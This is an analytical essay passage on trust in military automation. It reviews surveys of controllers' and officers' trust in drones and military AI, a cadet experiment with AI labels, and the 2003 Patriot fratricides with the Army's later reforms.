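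Askonas and Howard objected that fear of friendly fire from drones didn't match the record. Howard had directed both drones and manned aircraft in Iraq. They knew of one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had hit American troops, compared with dozens involving manned aircraft. If controllers trusted whichever aircraft had fewer known accidents, they should have preferred drones.

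The counts don't show that drones were safer, though, because manned aircraft carried out many more strikes. Anderson and colleagues report that Predators (an older type of armed drone) and Reapers accounted for 7 per cent of strikes in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2016. If their share had been 8 per cent throughout the wars and manned aircraft had caused 24 accidents, we would expect about two drone accidents at the same accident rate per strike. A count of one is well within the range expected by chance.

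Askonas and Howard thought unfamiliarity was a better explanation, since few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones before about 2010. Macdonald and Schneider found only weak support for this. Preferences did not differ significantly with service in Iraq or Afghanistan, or with experience directing an armed drone in combat. Respondents who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .31). Respondents who had more contact with drone pilots also supported drones more, though again not significantly (p = .11).

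These questions measured how much experience people had, not how well it had gone. A controller whose drone arrived too late would have given the same answers as one whose drone saved his patrol. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a track record, even one that respondents had seen for themselves.

Anderson and colleagues, nine officers who included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, also objected that fires observers aren't qualified to direct strikes and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from manned aircraft. They added that Macdonald and Schneider used snowball sampling, in which respondents recommend further respondents, and so may have reached circles of friends with similar opinions.

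These are real weaknesses, but including the wrong people can't easily explain a majority of 90 per cent. Even if half of the respondents didn't belong in the survey and that whole half chose the manned aircraft, 80 per cent of the rest would have chosen it too. Snowball sampling is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how much the controllers it missed differed from those it reached.

Researchers can investigate why people hold a belief without deciding whether it is true. This answers another objection, that Macdonald and Schneider had given up on explaining the preference when they declined to judge whether it was correct.

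The nine officers also cited controllers' use of Reapers in the fighting against the Islamic State group in Sirte, Libya. More than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes there were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly forces at significant risk of injury, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Controllers wouldn't have called in drones so often if they found them unacceptable in such situations. But they might have preferred a manned aircraft and still used a Reaper because it could stay overhead for longer and fire a smaller missile. Drone strikes increased alongside manned strikes, which shows that demand for both was growing but doesn't show that controllers had no preference.

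Anderson and colleagues suggest that poor performance might have caused some earlier distrust. Since 2001, Air Force Predator crews had received less than 4 per cent as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews, and some drones had bad radios or few weapons. If so, controllers would have been reacting to the limitations of the drones themselves rather than carrying over distrust from another machine. The officers thought that better performance had since earned controllers' trust. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

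Macdonald and Schneider published the full study as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. Nobody in the 2018 exchange reported a new survey of controllers, so the exchange didn't show whether their preference had changed.

### Isolating one feature of a system

In these scenarios, a drone differs from a manned aircraft in weapons, endurance and danger to the crew, so it is hard to tell which of these matters to a controller. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint survey, which varies many features at once and estimates the effect of each. His respondents were senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023.

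Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. A computer randomly chose nine features for each description. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko groups these features into the technology's use, outcomes and oversight.

In Lushenko's survey, a computer chose each system's level of autonomy independently of everything else, so the fully autonomous systems were, on average, about as precise and deadly as those under partial human control. Comparing two real systems wouldn't show whether officers distrust full autonomy itself, because the autonomous one might also be newer or deadlier. With trust rescaled to run from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for the fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those under partial control. Apart from chance, the 0.09 gap is the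 effect of autonomy.

| Change in the description | Effect on average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilians killed, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence, instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

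One step on the original scale equals 0.25, so the number of civilians killed changed trust by a little more than one step, and every other factor in the table changed it by less than half a step. Lushenko describes these figures as changes in the probability of trust, but they are changes in the average rating. Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other country had adopted it made a clear difference to trust.

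The table doesn't prove that officers care nearly three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. One officer's comment mentions systems that kill one or two thousand civilians. Going from almost no deaths to that many is a far bigger change than going from moderate to maximum precision. If Lushenko had compared a system that was always right with one that was usually wrong, precision might have mattered more.

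The deaths also indicate the system's track record, not only the stakes. Officers read that the technology had caused these deaths, not that a mistake could cause them. If a system had killed a thousand civilians, officers may have trusted it less because they expected it to perform badly again. To vary the stakes alone, a researcher would need to keep the system's error rate the same and change only how many people were near the target.

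The officers' written comments give some idea of how much risk they would tolerate. One was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. A third would never fully trust AI, however good it was. The comments Lushenko quotes are about casualties, human control and oversight. None mentions an earlier accident, but he quotes only a selection and didn't ask about history.

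These officers were more likely than West Point cadets to remember such accidents, because most were between 36 and 55 and so were roughly 15 to 35 when Patriot shot down allied aircraft. Yet their trust was mildly positive for most kinds of system. Trust in fully autonomous systems was above the midpoint of 0.5, and only trust in the deadliest systems, at 0.47, was below it. This suggests that people of that generation do not generally refuse to trust military AI, but the evidence is weak because there was no civilian group for comparison.

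Lushenko's article is about AI for strategic decisions, but its scenarios describe battlefield technology, including a fully autonomous strike system, which isn't a decision aid. He argues that officers probably apply similar criteria at every level of war, and invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. The results most relevant to the sergeant's route planner are those for intelligence systems under partial human control, which officers trusted more.

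In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow challenge a common assumption that junior personnel, including cadets, will readily trust AI in future wars. According to Lushenko's later article, the earlier work also found that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

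In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. That may be true, but showing it would require comparing cadets with and without such training. He also says that senior officers have learned from military culture to support systems they don't trust, because their leaders regard AI as essential for staying ahead of enemies. If so, an officer's support for a new aid is poor evidence that she has forgotten the mistakes of earlier ones.

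### Australian cadets with a simulated gun

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking how much they trusted a system. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played the operator of a remote-controlled gun protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only after positive identification of hostile intent.

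Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied mainly on their own eyes.

Cadets seem to have judged poorly by eye in one set of clips, in which the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, cadets who saw the clearer footage made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera. This means they shot roughly seven out of ten people who were carrying cameras. In the other set of clips they were right about 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for labels to help.

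Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes in the camera clips, but the cadets apparently made little use of them. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, however. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that, in the clearer version of these clips, the share of right decisions could have been anywhere from 12 percentage points lower to 18 points higher with correct labels than with wrong ones.

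The stakes might explain why cadets fired so readily. If they had failed to shoot a real attacker, the colleagues they were assigned to protect would have died. A cadet who considered that error worse than shooting a bystander might fire at a doubtful figure regardless of the label. Dobos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the cadets were responding to video clips, so no one was in real danger.

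They suggest that people may be more comfortable with what they see for themselves, and that the cadets may have been influenced by hearing at the start that the labels could be wrong. That warning was vague, unlike the exact false-alarm rate that raised trust in Knocton and colleagues' mine-hunting experiment. Since every cadet received it, the experiment can't show how much difference it made. Dobos and colleagues don't report asking the cadets about real accidents.

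### When risk is enough and when it isn't

When an officer trusts an AI system more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, her knowledge of past accidents can't by itself explain the difference, because it was the same when she judged both uses. The same reasoning applies to the Israeli experiments if participants were assigned to scenarios at random, since those who knew about past failures would have been spread across all the scenarios.

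Risk explains less well why the Israeli participants preferred human analysts in the first place, since higher stakes strengthen the preference for whichever adviser already seems more accurate. Memories of past failures could make a machine seem slightly less accurate, and so could unfamiliarity. Such memories might have no visible effect on routine work but affect decisions when civilians are near a target.

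Concern about responsibility could produce the same preference even in an officer who thinks both advisers are equally accurate and knows of no past automation failures. An analyst can answer questions from a commander before a strike and from an inquiry afterwards. Lushenko found some evidence that officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI trusted it more, and he suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

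Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking officers, before each decision, how often they expect the AI and the analyst to be right. If the estimates are equal and officers still prefer the analyst when many civilians could die, responsibility or control is the more likely reason. If they expect more mistakes from the AI, memories of past failures could still be the cause.

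## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and what the crews trusted

The officers in these surveys judged systems they had never used. The Patriot crews of 2003 were operating a system with a long and mixed record, and they had a minute or less to decide whether the object on their screens was about to kill them. Investigators concluded that these crews had trusted Patriot too much, which is the opposite of what we would expect if past failures make service members wary of automation.

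### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the display as a digital map of the sky, with icons for friendly, hostile and unknown objects. The computer follows each object's path, called a track, and classifies the object partly by how it flies. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

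In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) criticises automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence what the computer does. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control to the computer rather than sharing control with it.

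The modes differ most when both operators do nothing. In semi-automatic mode an enemy missile may then get through, while in automatic mode a friendly pilot may die. Since a crew in automatic mode can rely on the machine by doing nothing, a shot is poor evidence of what the crew believed.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would be at that height during a nuclear war, and a wasted shot would matter little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot operates lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" in this setting, meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. For example, the computer can classify a fighter descending towards an airfield as a missile diving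 at a nearby radar.

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on the number of friendly aircraft as on the quality of the rules. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during 30 days of war in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose a rule catches every missile and misclassifies only one friendly flight in 1,000. It would raise almost no false alarms if few friendly aircraft were flying, but in 2003 it would have raised about 41 along with the nine real ones, so more than four alarms in five would have been false.

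### Patriot's record before 2003

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. Some in the Army had wanted to use it routinely, but early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that it was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 on gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for an operator to manage each step by hand.

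Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, then lowered its estimate to 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the figure at 9 per cent, and the Israeli military put it at 2 per cent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public argument that followed, concentrating on two official Army studies and the work of two MIT scientists.

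The lesson an operator drew from 1991 would have depended on whose count she believed. The Beta(8,2) prior from the earlier example has an expected success rate of 80 per cent. After 45 successes and two failures, it becomes Beta(53,4), and the expected rate rises to 93 per cent. If we instead apply the auditors' 9 per cent to the same 47 missiles, we get roughly four successes and 43 failures. The prior then becomes Beta(12,45), and the expected rate falls to 21 per cent.

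Both numbers estimate how often Patriot hits a real missile, not how often it mistakes a friendly aircraft for one, which was the failure that mattered in 2003. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft, caused by wrong classifications in automatic mode. Because no aircraft was lost, these were easy to leave out of the record.

The opposite kind of failure did kill people. In the last days of the war, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) attributes the failure to a small error in the computer's clock. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, until the computer could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written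 a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect units to run the computer for so long.

A soldier who knew about Dhahran had good reason to doubt Patriot, but no obvious reason to hold fire. She might restart the computer more often and shoot sooner, since the 28 soldiers there died because a missile got through. Failures can therefore lower people's trust in a machine's aim while making them readier to act on its alarms. Only a history of false alarms would clearly give them a reason to hesitate.

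According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War that it grew complacent and put unwarranted trust in automatic mode. It later used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks and argued with the people who developed the system and its training, but he did not persuade them. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shoot-downs later told him that he had predicted everything in that paper.

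Hawley is vouching for his own foresight 25 years later, but test records support him. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of reports and found that a series of operational tests had revealed classification errors. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and the findings were never included in operators' training. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

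### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and the navigator.

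The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists a string of contributing causes:

- The Tornado's equipment for answering encrypted identification signals had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
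- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The approach route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.
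- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

British investigators thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. They estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 account gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but the gap affects how harshly we should judge the crew, since two people with a minute can look at a track again and argue about it, but with ten seconds can do little except follow their training.

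The British summary says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from headquarters. The computer did not fire by itself; the crew launched the missile, acting on a wrong classification. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

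### The standby order and the Navy F/A-18

Within days of the Tornado shoot-down, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes this to commanders who wanted a "second look" before each shot, but in an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he attributes it to the crews. Either way, the Army was relying less on Patriot. The change is good evidence that crews had become more cautious if they started it themselves, but it shows little about their trust if they were following orders.

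The precaution failed on 2 April, just after midnight:

1. Two batteries reported to their battalion's command post that an Iraqi ballistic missile was on its way, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.
2. The officer directing the battle there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that he wanted to prepare for a shot, not to take one.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired.
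4. There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars. Ding adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) instead cites unnamed Army sources who said that Patriot had displayed White's jet itself as a missile. Robert Riggs was a television reporter who had lived with the battalion before the invasion. The accounts may be compatible if the radars were following White's jet when they produced the ghost track. Central Command's public summary gave no reason for the error.

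The track was convincing because, according to Riggs's sources, several batteries were following it and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo, one of the battalion's batteries. The operators could have opened another page of data to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked.

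An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because, it said, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, although its summary didn't elaborate. On Hawley's account, the officer believed the track enough to get ready, but he never decided to let the computer fire. "Over-trust" describes his decision to get ready, but not the launch, which came from a mistake about the machine's settings. The standby practice had made that mistake possible because, under it, an order to prepare also made the system fire.

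### Three ways to count the errors

The two shoot-downs killed three people. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. He includes an incident in which a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, hurting no one. Patriot didn't fire in that incident, so 18 per cent is the better measure of how often its engagements went wrong.

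The rate looks very different from a cockpit. Two losses in about 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000.

An operator also needs to know the chance that a missile symbol on her screen is real. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. If there were 200, and we count each of the nine real missiles once, about one symbol in 23 was real. This estimate is very rough, because a single missile could appear on several batteries' screens and some false tracks were easier to recognise than others. But an operator who knew only that Patriot had hit nine missiles out of nine could trust the next symbol far too much.

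### Competing explanations

In 2004 Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began to study why the shoot-downs had happened. The team blamed designers for automating whatever they could and leaving the rest to the crews, and concluded that the crews had relied on the automation uncritically. Hawley's 2007 report quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army had also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines, and its own board thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley stresses that the crews did what the Army had taught them.

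The Defense Science Board's first criticism was of the identification equipment, whose encrypted mode had already performed poorly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second criticism was that Patriot had weak links to other air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

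Ding thinks known problems with Patriot survived until 2003 because of how the Army buys software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements, design the system and build it before operators try it. By then, the faults operators find are expensive to correct.

These explanations overlap, but they don't fit the two shoot-downs equally well.

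| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Strong: the crew acted on the classification, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft | Partial: the officer believed the track but didn't mean to fire yet |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | An officer unaware or forgetful of the automatic mode |
| Identification equipment | Strong: a reply would have prevented the shot | Weak, if the track was a missile that didn't exist |
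| Communications | Strong: the battery lacked a wider picture | Weak: headquarters saw the same false missile |
| Software acquisition | A known fault left uncorrected | A fault that was harder to find in testing |

Contact with headquarters seems to have made things worse for White, because the battalion's screens appeared to confirm the missile. Two radars that are interfering with each other can't provide independent confirmation. A link to a different kind of sensor, as the Defense Science Board wanted, might have helped more than a better link to another Patriot unit.

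Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, since they had so little time and information. That seems too strong, since a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado. On the night White died, the crew of another battery, Alpha, saw the other jet in his flight turn into a missile symbol. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and held fire. Alpha was about 100 miles further south, so its crew had more time. Still, both batteries had the same flawed software, so the software can't explain why one fired and the other didn't.

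Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how, more than 20 years later, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy jet after a similar misidentification. Such errors are therefore not limited to Patriot's software or its contractor.

The three explanations are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's publications and on the Defense Science Board, and Hawley's team worked partly from the military's own inquiries. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

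### Did the crews know only the successes?

Patriot's history before 2003 included near misses with friendly aircraft, 28 deaths at Dhahran and years of bad test results. The Army still trusted the system, so a mixed record doesn't by itself produce distrust. But a record can affect only the people who know it, and the crews may have heard about little besides the Scuds that Patriot hit.

Hawley says that users' training left out the test results, so they went on believing that Patriot wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles. According to a 2004 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Patriot's displays, the simulators didn't train operators for false targets. Before the invasion, a Patriot unit in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

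The first news Echo battery received about the Tornado was that its dead crew were at fault. A soldier who believed this could know about the shoot-down and still trust Patriot as much as before.

Other failures were hard to miss. The argument over 1991 had been public for a decade, and William Cohen, the outgoing defence secretary, had said in 2001 that Patriot "didn't work". More importantly, the battalion involved in White's death had seen its own equipment go wrong. Riggs was with the battalion in the weeks before the invasion, when its screens kept showing missiles that didn't exist. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon.

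Riggs later described operators wondering whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination" (quoted in the AI Incident Database). A soldier from a different unit, which shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war, told Riggs he had wondered at first whether the missile was real. White had named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last email home, UPI (2003) reported.

The reply may therefore be right about the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew belonged to another brigade, and the British summary describes its training but not what its members had seen or heard. If Riggs's reporting is accurate, the reply is wrong about Echo and its battalion. Riggs saw the pre-war problems himself, but he left before the F/A-18 was lost, and his account of that night depends on unnamed sources. The battalion's data recorders weren't working, so investigators couldn't reconstruct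 events exactly.

The soldiers had seen many false tracks but still believed this one, which Riggs's sources said didn't resemble any of the earlier ones. The operators may have learned to distrust tracks with certain oddities, and so found a track without them more convincing. That would be what Lee and See call functional specificity, applied to a fault that the operators only partly understood.

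Echo behaved differently the next day. While it was out of contact with headquarters, its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. It had the authority to fire, but its officers didn't trust the display and took no action. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. White's death may have made the officers more suspicious, although fifteen missiles at once would also have been harder to believe than one.

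### What the investigators could infer about trust

Investigators inferred the crews' trust from what the crews had done and how the Army had trained them. Major General Michael Vane was already worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the laboratory's study. The team's findings matched his impression, but the team had no trust ratings from before the shoot-downs to check it against.

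A crew can also fire without trusting the machine much. Suppose 20 soldiers will die if a missile is real and nobody stops it, and two airmen will die if the crew fires at a jet by mistake. If the crew has to choose at once, fewer people die on average if it fires whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in 11. An operator who thought the display was wrong nine times in ten should still shoot. She should wait only if she has time to learn more, so it matters a lot whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had ten seconds or a minute.

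Accident reports are better evidence about the organisation than about what individual operators believed. They can establish what instructors taught, what the screens displayed, which warnings reached which units and who gave what order. Based on this evidence, we can be fairly confident that the Army encouraged its crews to trust Patriot and didn't pass on reasons for doubt. But we can't distinguish an operator who believed the display from one who had doubts and followed the drill anyway.

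Crews with the same training also made the nine successful engagements. If they had hesitated and let a missile through, a board of inquiry might have criticised them for trusting Patriot too little. The false tracks that crews correctly ignored are even easier to overlook. If there were hundreds, operators must have let nearly all of them pass without firing. Some vanished before anyone had to decide, and keeping launchers on standby may have prevented firing at others, but so few firings are still hard to reconcile with absolute trust.

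## Whether distrust of Patriot lasted

The two shoot-downs gave everyone who operated Patriot or flew near it a reason to trust it less. That distrust would count as trust inertia only if it outlasted the faults that caused it. If the computer was still mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles years later, a crew that still doubted Patriot would be right. We therefore need to know how long people distrusted Patriot and whether it improved in the meantime.

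Distrust of Patriot may have lasted in some groups but not others, because they experienced the failures differently. A pilot in 2003 might have found a Patriot radar locked on to his jet, while a soldier who joined a battery in 2015 would probably know about the shoot-downs only from an instructor.

### Pilots who flew near the batteries

The clearest evidence of distrust comes from pilots. According to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, many allied pilots thought Patriot was a greater threat to them than any of Iraq's surface-to-air missiles. David Axe quotes the book in The National Interest's *Fact* (2021), along with an F-16 pilot who said, "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us." Pilots who felt this way could still have thought their odds were good, since Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000.

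Pilots' fear of Patriot also came from their own encounters with it. Lambeth describes pilots who found a Patriot radar locked on to them, released strips of metal to confuse it, turned hard and called the airborne controllers to make the battery break off. Each lock was a new sign that a crew might be about to fire. Pilots who were still afraid in April may have been reacting to what happened to them that week rather than to what they had heard about the Tornado.

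An F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar near Najaf on 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost. The Air Force said that he didn't know the radar was American. If so, he thought he was attacking an Iraqi battery, and the incident isn't evidence of his opinion of Patriot. Another F-16 pilot's comment is better evidence of distrust. He said that the batteries had been locking on to pilots regularly, and that there was now "one radar they can't target us with any more."

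The pilots' fear is closer to perceived risk than to an operator's low trust in a decision aid. They were exposed to decisions that other people made with Patriot, rather than choosing whether to accept its advice themselves, and they may have blamed the crews as much as the computer.

The pilots' remarks also describe a few weeks in 2003. The passages Axe quotes don't cover the same pilots' later years, and he calls the conflict between pilots and missile crews brief and "largely forgotten". Some pilots may have stayed wary of Patriot for the rest of their careers, but the quotations don't show whether they did.

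### Commanders who took away the right to fire

Units had already put their launchers on standby after the Tornado shoot-down. Hawley says that after the F/A-18 shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had acted within the rules on self-defence, but under the new order they would have needed permission to fire.

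Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot didn't fire again during the campaign, but luckily it faced no more ballistic missiles.

In Axe's somewhat different account of the response, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted identification signal, which was more reliable. The instruction to pilots addressed a weakness in the identification equipment, so it is not necessarily evidence that commanders had lost trust in Patriot's computer or crews.

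The limit on Patriot's authority to fire is the longest-lasting consequence that Hawley describes. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017, fourteen years later. This does not show that distrust lasted as long, because the restrictions may have remained for other reasons. An officer who lifted them could be blamed for the next fratricide, while keeping them carried little risk until enemy missiles arrived. After a few changes of command, they may also have seemed like the ordinary way of managing crowded airspace.

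Commanders had probably lowered their estimate of Patriot's reliability when they gave the original order, but the order alone doesn't prove it. By April 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the air and few Iraqi missiles, so a commander could reasonably have tightened control even if his opinion of the system hadn't changed since March. Hawley doesn't say how often later commanders reviewed the rule or what reasons they gave, and we would need to know both to tell whether distrust kept it in place.

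### What the Army changed and what it left alone

The Army Research Laboratory gave its first findings to Major General Vane in October 2004. It wanted real operator control over decisions to fire, and more expert operators. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) discuss what the second aim would require in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, citing an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become even an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000.

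The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations, including exercises with surprises for the crews. Hawley's 2017 report gives some idea of how far the Army got in carrying out such recommendations.

| Aim or criticism after the shoot-downs | Hawley's assessment in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Crews should know that the computer can be wrong | The Army accepts this, perhaps its most important change |
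| People should control decisions to fire | The chain of command now provides more oversight |
| Training should include confusing cases | Courses include incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learn how to check a classification |
| Crews had too little training | Courses are not substantially longer, and most changes are additions to the old curriculum |
| Operators need long practice | Soldiers still leave the job before they become truly proficient |

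The Army changed what it told crews about the computer more readily than it changed how long they trained or stayed in the job. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues named three obstacles to producing adaptable crews: too little time in training and in the job, poor training methods, and trainees' lack of motivation to develop as professionals. Eleven years later, Hawley was still complaining about the first two.

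Short courses are an odd choice for an army that deeply distrusts Patriot. If the computer may be wrong, the Army needs people who can catch its mistakes, and they need practice. Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An army can therefore teach its soldiers to doubt a system while organising their careers in a way that leaves them dependent on it. But the Army has many other demands on its soldiers' time, so short courses don't prove that it trusted Patriot.

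Hawley had recommended some of these reforms himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of them. He also gives no course lengths or dates, so we can't tell whether the Army was still improving in 2017 or had started to slip back.

### Crews after 2003

One good sign that a crew became more suspicious is that Echo battery's officers refused to fire at fifteen supposed ballistic missiles the day after the battery's missile killed Nathan White. We can't infer anything about crews' trust from the lack of further launches after the Air Force took away their authority to fire on their own, because even a crew that believed every symbol on the screen would have held fire unless it got permission.

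Most of the soldiers who remembered the 2003 war would soon have left. If a hypothetical quarter of Patriot operators had left each year, fewer than 2 in 100 of those serving in 2003 would have remained by 2017. But senior specialists who stay for decades may have an influence on recruits far out of proportion to their numbers.

Hawley and colleagues wrote that operators must walk "a fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust", and they wanted training to teach that balance. They warned that adding the anomalies of 2003 to exercises wouldn't be enough, because the next war would produce different ones.

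Later events seem to justify their warning. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced a new situation. If these operators had inherited a general distrust of Patriot, we would most expect them to hold back when they saw something unfamiliar on the screen. They may instead have learned to doubt tracks that resembled the famous mistakes and to believe the rest.

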